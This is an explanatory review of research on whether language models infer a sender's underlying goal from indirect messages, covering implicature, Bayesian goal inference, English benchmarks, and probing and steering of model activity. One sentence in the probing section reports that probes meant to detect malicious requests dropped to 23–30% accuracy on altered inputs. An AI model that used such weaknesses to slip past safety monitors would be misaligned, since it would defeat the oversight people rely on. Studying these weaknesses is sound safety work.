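# Whether Language Models Can Infer a Person's Goal from a Message, and Whether the Inference Survives Translation

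## What a message says, what its sender wants, and where translation comes in

People often write one thing in order to achieve another, so a reader has to infer the sender's goal from the words, the situation and the habits of people who talk that way. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *VakyArth*, a set of test questions in four Indian languages. A mother walks into her son's room at 11 a.m. and says, "Beta, kya aaj chutti hai kya?" The Hindi means "Son, is it a holiday today?", but she is telling him to get up and get to work.

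The literal content of her message is a question about the date. Her communicative intent, or what she is trying to do by sending it, is to give an order. Her underlying goal is the outcome she wants, a son who is out of bed and working, which she never mentions. A son who answers "No, it's Tuesday" has made a literal error by taking the message at face value. One who hears an order but thinks she wants the room tidied has understood her intent but not her goal. He may also judge her mood and how she regards him. This is a social attribution, and he can get it wrong while getting the rest right.

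Researchers in artificial intelligence studied this problem long before there were language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word of a text. In *Why Ask?*, Hobbs and Robinson (1979) examined indirect answers in conversations about a shared task and found that some addressed the higher goals behind a question rather than the question itself.

### Implicature, indirect speech acts and theory of mind

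The philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988) was the first to study systematically how speakers mean something other than what their sentences mean. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Her sentence doesn't mention the party, but Alan learns that she isn't going. Grice called this implicature, meaning that a message conveys in context without stating it. On his account, Alan presumes that Barb is cooperating, which involves being truthful, informative enough, relevant and clear. Her remark about work would be irrelevant unless it bore on the party, and she can't be at both at once, so she must mean no. To infer this, Alan needs the ordinary meaning of her words, the context, some background knowledge, and reason to think that Barb shares that context and knowledge.

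Critics object that the same reasoning would justify many inferences that listeners don't make. From "Some athletes smoke", a listener concludes that not all of them do, because a speaker who could have said "all" would have said it. The speaker could also have said "several", but listeners don't conclude that it is false that several athletes smoke. One reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that listeners rely on pragmatic conventions, which are customary ways of implying things that people learn along with their native language. If so, general intelligence and a dictionary will not always be enough to understand a stranger's hint. Listeners can also be wrong to presume that a speaker is cooperating. A defendant asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery may answer that he took his mother to the hospital that day, hoping the jury will wrongly conclude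 that he wasn't in the bank.

An indirect speech act is an utterance whose form differs from its function, such as "Can you pass the salt?" used as a request. The theory behind the term separates the content of an utterance from its force. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry, "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat, all with the same content. J. L. Austin, whose lectures shaped the theory, also separated the act from its effect: a speaker can urge someone to shut the door just by saying "I urge you to", but cannot persuade anyone just by saying "I persuade you". The distinction between communicative intent and underlying goal is similar: a mother who orders her son to get up fulfills her communicative intent once he understands the order, but achieves her goal only when he is up.

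A sender means the reader to recognise an intent, whereas a goal can be apparent even if the sender didn't mean to convey it. For example, someone who asks a smoker whether he intends to quit probably hopes that he will, but it is doubtful that the question is a suggestion. Some philosophers hold that every supposed indirect speech act is only a sign of what the speaker hopes or wants. Either way, "What is she asking for?" and "What does she want?" can have different correct answers, so a test that treats them as one question will mark some good answers wrong.

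Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists usually test it in young children with a false-belief task, in which the child must predict what a character will do when the character is mistaken about, say, where an object is (Bambini and Lecce, 2025, *At the heart of human communication*). Grice tied meaning to what speakers intend, so it was natural to suppose, as some theorists have, that understanding implied meaning is just theory of mind applied to talk.

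Bosco, Tirassa and Gabbatore (2018), in *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap*, argue that theory of mind tests have helped to blur the distinction between the two. In one item of the widely used Strange Stories test, Ann's mother brings her a favourite meal, Ann goes on watching television, and the mother says, "That is what I call politeness!" To explain the remark, a child must know how people use sarcasm and recognise that the mother is cross. Some studies of schizophrenia used irony or indirect requests to measure theory of mind, then found that deficits in it accompanied trouble understanding implied meaning. Such a link is expected when the same task measures both. Studies that used separate tasks got mixed results. Some patients with schizophrenia struggle with implied meaning but show no deficit in theory of mind, while studies of bulimia and alcoholism found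 the reverse.

Bosco and colleagues also suggest that a listener can infer "not all of them" from "some of the pictures are birds" without thinking about anyone's mind. But Bambini and Lecce report a brain study that casts some doubt on this example, because the regions that serve theory of mind took part in the same inference. They conclude that the strength of the link varies with the task, the age of the people and the group they belong to.

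Tests of language models contain the same mixture. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with people on a battery of tests. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, the battery includes false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and faux pas. An overall score on such a battery would not show whether a model can take a hint, because a model might track who knows what in a story and still take the mother's question literally.

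### Goal inference as a calculation

A reader who hears an order in the holiday question is weighing explanations, and Bayes' rule gives the weighing an exact form:

P(goal | message, context) ∝ P(message | goal, context) × P(goal | context)

The left side is how probable a goal is once the reader has seen the message. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The reader works out the right side for every candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one. The prior, P(goal | context), is how likely the sender was to have that goal before writing anything. To judge it, a reader needs to know about the situation and people, for instance that a mother seldom has to ask her son what day it is. The likelihood, P(message | goal, context), is how likely a person with that goal would be to choose these words out of all the ways of pursuing it. A reader needs to know how people talk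 to judge this.

Computer scientists use the same rule to guess a goal from a series of observed actions. For language, the best-known version is the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of models that turn Grice's reasoning into explicit probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) explain it in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*. In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) give the example of a customer who asks for iced tea at a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. The model barista assumes that customers choose questions whose answers will help them decide what to order. It infers the preferences that would have prompted the question, then picks the reply most useful to someone with those preferences, which is that the café has no iced tea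 but does have iced coffee.

People answer in much the same way. Across 30 such scenes, 52% of their typed replies offered the closest substitute, 10% listed everything in stock, and none offered only the irrelevant item. Tsvilodub and colleagues also asked 50 people to explain why a reply of this kind made sense. They cited what the customer wanted in 43% of the explanations, cited features that mattered for that purpose in another 20%, and mentioned only the similarity of the drinks in 21%. The researchers call this mild support for their model, which seems fair for a small exploratory study.

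Some invented numbers show how much the likelihood can change the inferred goal. Suppose that only two goals are possible, and that before the mother speaks, a reader thinks it 95% likely that she wants her son up and 5% likely that she wants to know whether it is a holiday. If she wanted to know, she would use these words half the time. A reader from a place where parents often hint might expect one in ten mothers who want their sons up to put it this way, and the formula then gives a 79% chance that she wants him up. A reader from a place where parents simply say "get up" might expect one in a hundred. For that reader the chance is only 28%, so the literal reading is more likely, even though both readers have the same sentence, time of morning and prior.

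*The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (2024) uses a likelihood ratio to distinguish sincere questions from rhetorical ones. Someone who wants information is unlikely to ask a question whose answer is obvious whatever the asker believes, so such a question is evidence that the asker wants to convey something.

The likelihood is the term that depends most on a language community's conventions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* that politeness norms differ across cultures. According to Singh and colleagues, South Asian politeness norms rely particularly heavily on indirect speech acts. The prior also depends on custom, since manners partly determine what a host wants from a departing guest, but much of it is knowledge about people that carries over from one language to another.

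The formula also ranks only the goals that a reader has thought of. When Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose goals for the customers in their scenes, its suggestions were plausible but stayed close to the item the customer had asked for. People's suggestions were more varied and often involved social goals. A model that proposes only goals close to the request could apply the formula correctly and still miss a goal such as avoiding conflict or seeking praise.

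### Whether predicting words can teach a model about intentions

A language model learns how people talk mostly from documents, which do not come with a record of what their writers believed or wanted. Critics have concluded that a model trained on text alone cannot represent the goals behind language. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that in a narrow sense it can.

Andreas starts from how people produce text. A person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance. The model has access only to the utterances, but these carry evidence of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them, because the same author with the same purposes wrote both the opening of a document and its later sentences. Suppose a text begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to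 predict what else a person with that belief would believe. A model that can infer the kind of author from the opening will predict the rest better, and models are trained to predict text well. Andreas therefore claims that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next.

Andreas demonstrates the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network on them without any labels for the authors. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article could identify the type of author with 98%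 accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

This refutes the strongest version of the objection, that text can teach a model nothing about its authors. But it is a favourable case, because authors with different beliefs wrote visibly different articles. When two goals lead people to write exactly the same thing, a model cannot tell the goals apart from those messages alone, however many it sees. The holiday question on its own is an example, since a mother could ask it in the same words because she has forgotten the date or because she has lost patience. A model could learn the difference from the surrounding text, where the son groans and gets up or the narrator mentions that the mother is annoyed. It will have been trained on more such text in a language with a lot of written dialogue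 than in one with little.

Andreas concedes much of this. He writes that learning hidden causes from unlabelled data often yields the wrong ones, and that the studies he reviews reveal only narrow aspects of belief and desire. Those studies all used English, and he expects the inferences to be weaker or missing in languages with less training text. He was writing about the models of 2022, including GPT-3. The strongest models of December 2026 are far more capable, so only tests in other languages can show how much of that gap remains.

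### Three ways to handle a message that is not in English

In direct reading, the model receives the message in its original language. Whether it correctly infers what the mother wants then depends on how well it has learned Hindi and the habits of people who speak it.

In the translate-first approach, a person or a program translates the message into English, and the model receives only the translation. This is attractive because models usually have more training text in English than in any other language. "Son, is it a holiday today?" is a faithful translation by the ordinary standard, which requires a translation to have the same content as the original. But sentences with the same content can differ in force and implicature. In an example from the *Implicature* entry, Irene's friend wants to know what a bird is called in English, and she tells him by saying "This is a widgeon". The German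 sentence with the same meaning, "Dies ist eine Pfeife", would imply that the name is "Pfeife". The holiday question loses something smaller in translation. The Hindi uses the question word *kya* twice, but the English does not show the repetition, so a reader of the English cannot consider whether it matters. A reader who does not know that the message was in Hindi will also judge it by the habits of English speakers. Unless the translator knew more than the message contained, the translation cannot hold more evidence about the sender than the original did.

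In the third arrangement, the model reads the original message directly but reasons in English. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the language of those steps, called the reasoning language, can differ from the language of the message. A model may restate the mother's question in English in its first line and reason from the restatement, and it can then lose the same things a translator would. But it can still go back to the Hindi, which a model given only a translation cannot do.

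Translators can also infer part of the meaning themselves. One who understands what the mother means might write "Are you planning to stay in bed all day?" If a model's output then describes this as an order to get up, it mostly reflects the translator's inference.

Evidence about any of these arrangements therefore has to show separately whether the model can infer the goal from a text that contains the cues, and whether the text it receives still contains them. Suppose a model reads the English version of the scene and answers that the mother wants to know the date. If careful English speakers reading the same lines see that she wants her son to get up, the model missed cues that were there, and a better model might catch them. If those readers make the same mistake but Hindi speakers reading the original do not, the translation lost the cues, and even a better model would need the Hindi.

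## How well models infer goals from English messages

Tests in English show most clearly what models can do by themselves, because translation can't explain their mistakes.

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on replies that imply yes or no. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the implied answer is no. Models trained only to predict text did much worse than people, and so did models then fine-tuned (trained further) on conversations. Models fine-tuned on instructions that changed from one example to the next did significantly better. The researchers estimated that the best model trained only to predict text would need at least five times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to match them. Predicting text may teach a model something about what people mean, as Andreas argued,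 but models showed much more of this understanding after fine-tuning on varied instructions.

*InterIntent* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in a social deduction game, where players try to work out one another's hidden roles. The models chose their own intentions with 88% accuracy but trailed people by 20% at inferring what other players intended. Inferring others' intentions is harder for anybody, because players know their own role but have to guess everyone else's. The game also gives players reasons to mislead one another, which removes the cooperation that Grice's account relies on.

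### Whether answers follow the request or its wording

A model can answer a request well without working out what the user wants, for instance because the wording resembles something in its training data. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) therefore tests whether a model's answers stay the same when only the wording changes, and change when the request does, rather than whether the answers are right. A traveller who asks for a faster way to Terminal B should get the same help as one who complains that Terminal B is far away and asks about shortcuts.

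In their strict definition, a model comprehends intent if any two prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of responses, and any two with different intents produce different distributions. This is too strict in practice, since "three" and "3" would count as different answers. Kunievsky and Evans therefore convert each response to a value, such as a number, and divide up the variation in those values:

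IS + AS + MU = 1

Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share of the variation that comes from changing what the user asks for. Articulation sensitivity (AS) is the share that comes from rewording the same request. Model uncertainty (MU) is what remains, the variation between answers to an identical prompt. If v is the value of an answer, I the intent and p the prompt, and the values are scaled so that their total variance is one, then:

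- IS = Var(E[v | I]), the variance of the average answer from one intent to another
- AS = E[Var(E[v | p] | I)], the variance of the average answer from one wording to another within an intent, averaged over intents
- MU = E[Var(v | p)], the variance of repeated answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts

Suppose a user asks how many minutes it takes to drive across town, either on Sunday morning or during Monday rush hour. Each request has two wordings, and the model answers each wording twice.

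| Request | Wording | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday morning | A | 18, 24 | 21 |
| Sunday morning | B | 26, 32 | 29 |
| Monday rush hour | A | 28, 34 | 31 |
| Monday rush hour | B | 36, 42 | 39 |

The eight answers average 30 minutes, and their variance, or average squared distance from 30, is 50. The Sunday answers average 25 and the Monday answers 35, each 5 minutes from the overall average, so the request contributes 5² = 25 to the variance. Each wording's average is 4 minutes from its request's average, which contributes 4² = 16. Each answer is 3 minutes from its wording's average, which contributes 3² = 9. Dividing these by 50 gives an IS of 50%, an AS of 32% and an MU of 18%. The model allows for traffic, but rewording the question changes its estimate by 8 minutes, almost as much as the 10 minutes from changing the day.

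Kunievsky and Evans combine these shares into two scores. The meaningful variability share, MVS = IS / (IS + AS), leaves out the random part. In this example, it is 25/41, or 0.61. The intent comprehension index is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS, 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS), which comes to 0.55. The index is high only if answers depend strongly on the request and weakly on the wording.

For the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question had twelve versions that asked for different quantities, and ten wordings. Five models gave about 1.77 million answers in total. Changes in the request accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in answers from the two smallest models, LLaMA 3.2 3B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, and around 50% of the variation in answers from LLaMA 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3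 27B.

LLaMA 3B, for example, gave almost the same spread of answers whatever the time of day when it estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour, so its IS was 3%. LLaMA 70B distinguished well between waiting for a bus, a parcel and a doctor, with an IS of 76%. When Gemma 27B estimated how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events, wording accounted for 69% of the variation. Some wordings produced answers of around 40 hours, and others produced many above 100.

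Larger models generally scored higher on the index, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored nearly as well as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. The larger models' answers also varied more with wording, mainly because the small models' answers barely changed at all. In a separate loan test, some rewordings systematically shifted LLaMA 70B's decision on the same applicant.

GPT-4.1 reworded each question by translating it through several dissimilar languages and back into English. If a translation changed what the question asked for, the method would wrongly count the effect of that change as sensitivity to wording. Two annotators compared 200 rewordings with their originals; one judged that 95% kept the intent, and the other 91%. These results are reassuring for questions about bicycles, whose purpose is plain from their literal content, but they don't show that the procedure would preserve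 a purpose that is only hinted at.

The study also measures something narrower than goal inference, because its questions state what the user wants to know. A model that treated every phrasing of the mother's holiday question as a question about the date would pass the consistency half of the test. A test would need messages that don't state the user's goal to catch that mistake.

### Inferring goals from what people do

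Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used stories about a game show. Alice is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, sometimes through locked doors, and the reader has to judge from her actions which one she wants. NIPE divides the work between a language model and a planning program. GPT-3.5 translates the story into code that describes the course, its rules and Alice's actions. The program then builds a map that fits the description, works out the cheapest route to each trophy, and applies Bayes' rule with Alice's actions in place of a message:

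P(goal | start, actions) ∝ P(goal | start) × P(actions | goal)

Each trophy's prior probability is inversely proportional to the effort needed to reach it, so nearer trophies start out more likely. The likelihood is based on the assumption that Alice usually, though not always, takes steps that get her to her goal with little effort. This method is called inverse planning because the program works backwards from the actions to the plan that would explain them.

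In one story, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. Silver starts out more likely than bronze, by a ratio of 1/3 to 1/5, and her first three steps fit both. The fourth takes her past the silver trophy, which would be a wasted step if she wanted the silver. NIPE and the human participants inferred that she was heading for the bronze. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, used on their own, favoured the silver.

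Across 18 stories, NIPE's probabilities had a correlation of 0.927 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 0.658 and GPT-3.5 only 0.100. The comparison with GPT-3.5 is the most informative because NIPE used the same model to translate the stories into code. GPT-3.5 translated them well enough for a planner to infer the goals, but when it inferred the goals directly, its answers barely correlated with people's ratings.

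The game show suits a planner, though, because it has three possible goals, known rules and a measure of the effort each route takes. Nobody supplies a list of what a mother might want from her son, or a measure of the downside to her of hinting. The stories also describe actions, so a reader doesn't have to work out why a sender chose particular words. And Ying and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering, as many later models do by default, so the gap in 2023 is weak evidence about current models.

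### Conversations and replies

In a conversation, a model that is unsure what someone wants can ask. *Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking helps when the other speaker is hard to understand. GPT-4o-mini played a character who was vague, culturally indirect, or too emotional to explain things clearly. An indirect character might say "We'll think about it" to refuse, and the partner might take it as a postponement. A second model played the partner. Each had a private goal, and they talked for up to 20 turns. The researchers ran 180 conversations with each kind of character and 180 with an ordinary speaker, and GPT-4o rated the pair's mutual understanding on a five-point scale.

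With GPT-4o-mini as the partner, average mutual understanding fell from 4.56 with an ordinary speaker to 2.41 with an indirect one, 2.03 with an emotional one and 1.76 with a vague one. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model also did much worse with difficult speakers. Telling the partner to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase to confirm its understanding barely helped. With vague speakers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.91 without this advice and 1.90 with it. Training Qwen2.5-7B on successful conversations raised the score only to 2.15.

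Human raters' scores for mutual understanding correlated at 0.79 with GPT-4o's, so the automatic scoring alone doesn't explain the drop. The four models, all small or from 2024, repaired misunderstandings poorly even when told how. But the researchers instructed the difficult characters to do things that block understanding, such as withholding confirmation, so even an attentive person might have got little out of them. No people played the partner's role for comparison, so the study can't show how much better a person would have done.

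In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) asked whether users notice when a reply addresses what they meant. They wrote 30 messages that each implied a wish for information, a wish for guidance, or a feeling. For example, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" implies a wish for guidance. Fifty-one people labelled the messages, and on a typical message 72% of them chose the most common label. GPT-4o chose that label for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22, Mistral 7B for 16, Llama 2 for 15 and GPT-3.5 for 10. Random guessing among the three labels would match about 10.

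Hota and Jokinen then had five models reply to each message, sometimes with a short description of the kind of meaning it implied and sometimes without. In ratings by 84 people, the replies written with the description scored higher for relevance and overall quality, usually by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale. When another 29 people compared ten pairs of replies side by side, they preferred the reply written with the description 67.6% of the time. Hota and Jokinen chose those pairs from cases where the ratings differed by more than two points, so the typical preference is probably weaker. The experiment is good evidence that users value replies to what they meant, but it doesn't show that a model can infer this unaided, because the descriptions supplied the kind of intent.

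### Whether success rests on shallow cues

Some researchers object that a model can score well on tests like these without inferring anybody's goal. It might have learned that "Can you pass the salt?" is nearly always a request, or have seen the test in its training data. It might also choose the option that sounds most like a typical correct answer. And a prompt that asks what a speaker is implying reveals that the message has an implied meaning.

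*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) blocks the simplest of these shortcuts by keeping a question the same and changing the situation. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is gaming, he is telling her to stop and do it. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is letting them know that she hasn't done hers. Each item has five options, and the wrong ones are readings that would suit the question in another situation, so knowing what the question usually means doesn't help. GPT-4o generated the situations, and the researchers kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed.

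On the full set, GPT-5-mini scored 71% without special prompting and GPT-4o scored 82%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on material it had written, but GPT-5-mini's score is hard to explain by memorised meanings alone. But some of the cues are unusually explicit. The father asks "sternly" and the student is "panicked", whereas real messages seldom describe the sender's mood.

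Arai and Ren also report results on 400 harder items. People averaged 88% on these, while OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. The items were chosen partly because models and people tended to disagree on them, so the gap between people and models is larger than it would be on ordinary questions. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, since the paper gives GPT-4o's accuracy on these items as 76% in one place and 62% in another.

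The models' errors are more informative than their total scores. In one example, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People interpreted this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The model didn't treat the question as a plain request for information, but it misjudged the older sibling's attitude by giving too much weight to their confidence. Arai and Ren found that models often chose hostile interpretations where people chose more charitable ones. An analyst who relied on a model to judge a sender's attitude would need to know about this bias.

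Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tried to prevent shortcuts by asking what a listener would do instead of what a speaker meant. One character asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken, and the researchers vary who knows that it's broken. GPT-4o-mini often chose the wrong action, and its accuracy showed no clear pattern across the conditions. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that earlier successes may reflect statistical associations. A test of one small model is too little evidence for that conclusion, and some items don't distinguish well between taking the words as a request and taking them as a question. If only the listener knows about the handle, he should say that the window won't open under either reading.

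NIPE's game show stories give more direct evidence that models can rely on a shallow cue. In some of them, a key opens only doors of a different colour. In those stories, GPT-3.5's judgements ran opposite to people's, as if it had matched keys to doors of the same colour. GPT-4 followed the different-colour rule in some stories but apparently not in others.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tests whether models infer that a roundabout phrase describes something unusual. For example, "Larry caused the car to stop" implies that he probably didn't just use the brakes. Gemini Flash-Lite got none of 188 items right when asked directly, 41 when asked to reason step by step, and all 188 when the prompt brought in the linguistic principle. The model could apply the principle but didn't do so by itself, and people who receive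 hints seldom get such a prompt.

The objection therefore holds for some models and tests, but not in general. Shallow cues clearly affected GPT-3.5 and sometimes GPT-4, and wording affected all five models that Kunievsky and Evans tested. Yet a model that used only the words of a question could not do well on DRInQ, where the answer depends on the situation. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) similarly report that models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many standard theory-of-mind tests but can still fail when a test is changed slightly.

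### Results on newer models

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much reasoning they write. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) uses this setting to test whether more reasoning helps a model understand what speakers mean. The study covers 40 open models and seven closed ones.

More reasoning often made models interpret "some" and "or" more literally. One question was whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Reasoning significantly reduced how often 30 of the 40 open models drew this kind of inference for at least one of the two words. GPT-5 drew it less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort, by about 21 percentage points for "some" and 19 for "or". Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" 52% of the time when it had to answer early in its reasoning, and 1% of the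 time by the end. It seems to have considered the ordinary meaning, then rejected it after checking what "some" strictly entails.

Accuracy showed no such decline on replies whose meaning depends on the situation, like "I wore gloves". On one collection of indirect answers, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models tested on it got significantly worse. GPT-5 gained about 6 points on a different set, which is within the margin of error. The mother's question about the holiday is more like these replies than like "some", because a reader has to combine her words with the time of day and the fact that her son is still in bed. More reasoning should help models interpret it, or at least not make them worse.

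The results also depend on the model and the answer format. Reasoning made DeepSeek-V4 interpret "some" less literally. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less literal, by 21 points, when the options were yes and no, but about 5 points more literal when there were three options. A score from one format can therefore be misleading, even for a recent model.

Published studies of goal inference in English have tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and *PILAPS* (2026), a test in English and Chinese from November, adds Gemini-3.5-Flash. The strongest public models of December 2026 are more capable than any of these. The studies that most resemble real communication used much weaker models. GPT-4o was the best model that Hota and Jokinen tested, and GPT-4o-mini was among the four partners in Social Veil. The low scores in those studies are a poor guide to what the best models can do now,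 and none of the studies here measured how often the best models still misjudge a sender's goal in an ordinary message.

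## What a model's internal activity shows about inferred intent

A bad reply doesn't show whether a model misunderstood what the person wanted. If a model criticises a poem whose author wanted praise, it may have missed this wish, or it may have recognised it and criticised the poem anyway. Researchers can try to tell which happened by examining the numbers the model computes between receiving the message and replying.

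### How a probe works

A language model splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's internal activity.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from this activity. To train one, researchers collect messages whose property they already know, such as whether the sender wants praise or criticism. They record the activity at one layer and fit a weight for each number. For a new message with activity h, the probe computes

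P(criticism | h) = σ(w · h + b)

w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If a layer produced only two numbers, each message would be a point on a sheet of paper, and the probe would separate the two kinds of message with a straight line.

If a probe classifies new messages correctly, something in the model's activity correlates with the property, but it may reflect only a superficial difference between messages that have the property and messages that don't. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect malicious requests from the activity of Gemma-3-4b-it scored 99% on data like their training data. They scored only 23% to 30% on altered versions of that data, because they had learned surface patterns.

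A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the model's internal activity while it writes and seeing whether the output changes. In an early case described by Andreas, Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One number in the network's internal state predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and holding that number high or low made the network write praise or complaints.

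### Recognition or evaluation

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) used a probe to look for communicative intent. In each message, a sender shares something they made and wants it either recognised as an accomplishment or evaluated critically. One message begins, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," and another begins, "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Both end, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent and made 120 messages about 60 objects.

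The probe used the activity of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from 2024, just before the model began its reply. Because both versions of a message end identically, any difference at that point had to come from the opening. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until every pair had served as the test. At layer 24 of 36, its accuracy was 1.00. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, no better than guessing, because the words that marked an intent in one phrasing didn't mark it in another. The probe's accuracy was lower in earlier layers (0.74 at layer 6 and 0.94 at layer 18), which suggests that the model computes the distinction gradually.

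Probes also scored 1.00 on Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored 0.99 on versions of Qwen-3B and Llama-8B without instruction training, so these models had learned the distinction by predicting text, as one would expect from Andreas's argument.

These senders say what they want, though, so a model needs to recognise a paraphrase rather than infer a hidden wish. Counting words is a weak baseline for recognising paraphrases. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed models for what a request would require of them, and compared its probes with a stronger baseline, sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). On requests with misleading wording, its probe of Llama 3.1 8B scored 60%, and the embeddings scored 37%. Kwon's probes might also have beaten such a baseline, but Kwon didn't report the comparison.

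In a harder version of the experiment, the sender doesn't state the wish but mentions something that is supposed to imply it. Saying that the object is a birthday present for their mother implies a wish for recognition, and saying that it is going in a portfolio implies a wish for evaluation. Probes scored 0.87 to 0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for counting words.

A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probes might have been detecting warmth. To check, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent. Probes trained only on the warm messages classified the neutral ones with 0.83 accuracy on Qwen-3B and 0.63 on Llama-8B. A probe that detected only warmth would have scored about 0.50, so warmth can't be the whole explanation. But probes trained and tested on messages of the same warmth scored 1.00, so much of what they detected didn't carry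 over to a new context, especially in Llama.

Kwon also decided which intent each message implied, without asking other people to judge. Someone adding a birdhouse to a portfolio may well be hoping for praise. If readers would disagree about the intent, the probes may partly be distinguishing personal from professional settings.

The probes had only two options to choose between, which is easier than inferring what someone wants from a real message. Kwon also tried another pair of unstated wishes, in which someone describes a difficulty and wants either support or help solving it. The probes scored 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 for counting words. This is some evidence that the finding extends beyond praise and criticism.

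### Representing an intent and acting on it

Kwon then checked whether the models' replies respected the wish for recognition, which meant not offering feedback, criticism or help. Only 65% of Qwen-3B's replies did, even though the probe could identify the intent every time. Kwon scored the replies using a list of telltale phrases, and the scores matched the majority of three human raters on 88% of a sample of 60 replies.

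To steer the model, Kwon used a probe's weights as a direction and added it to the activity at a later layer while the model wrote its reply:

h′ = h + c × s × v

In this formula, v is the list of weights scaled to a length of one, s is the average size of the activity at that layer, and c sets the strength. Qwen-3B respected the wish for recognition 82% of the time with c at 0.5 and 98% of the time with c at 1. Stronger steering made the replies incoherent.

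| Model | Respected the wish by default | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models show the failure that interested Kwon. Their activity distinguished the two intents perfectly, but they often replied as though the sender had asked for feedback. The other three mostly respected the wish without steering. A model's activity can therefore carry information about an intent without the model acting on it. Tests that score only replies, including some in the previous section, may underestimate what models infer.

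The sender's intent still affected the three failing models' replies. They gave feedback to 68% to 80% of senders who asked for evaluation, but to only about 35% to 43% of those who wanted recognition. They seem to have had a strong tendency to offer feedback, which the sender's wish only partly offset. Telling Qwen-3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised its score from 65% to 93%, nearly as much as steering did. But a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, apparently because the model treated the instruction as a reason to offer help.

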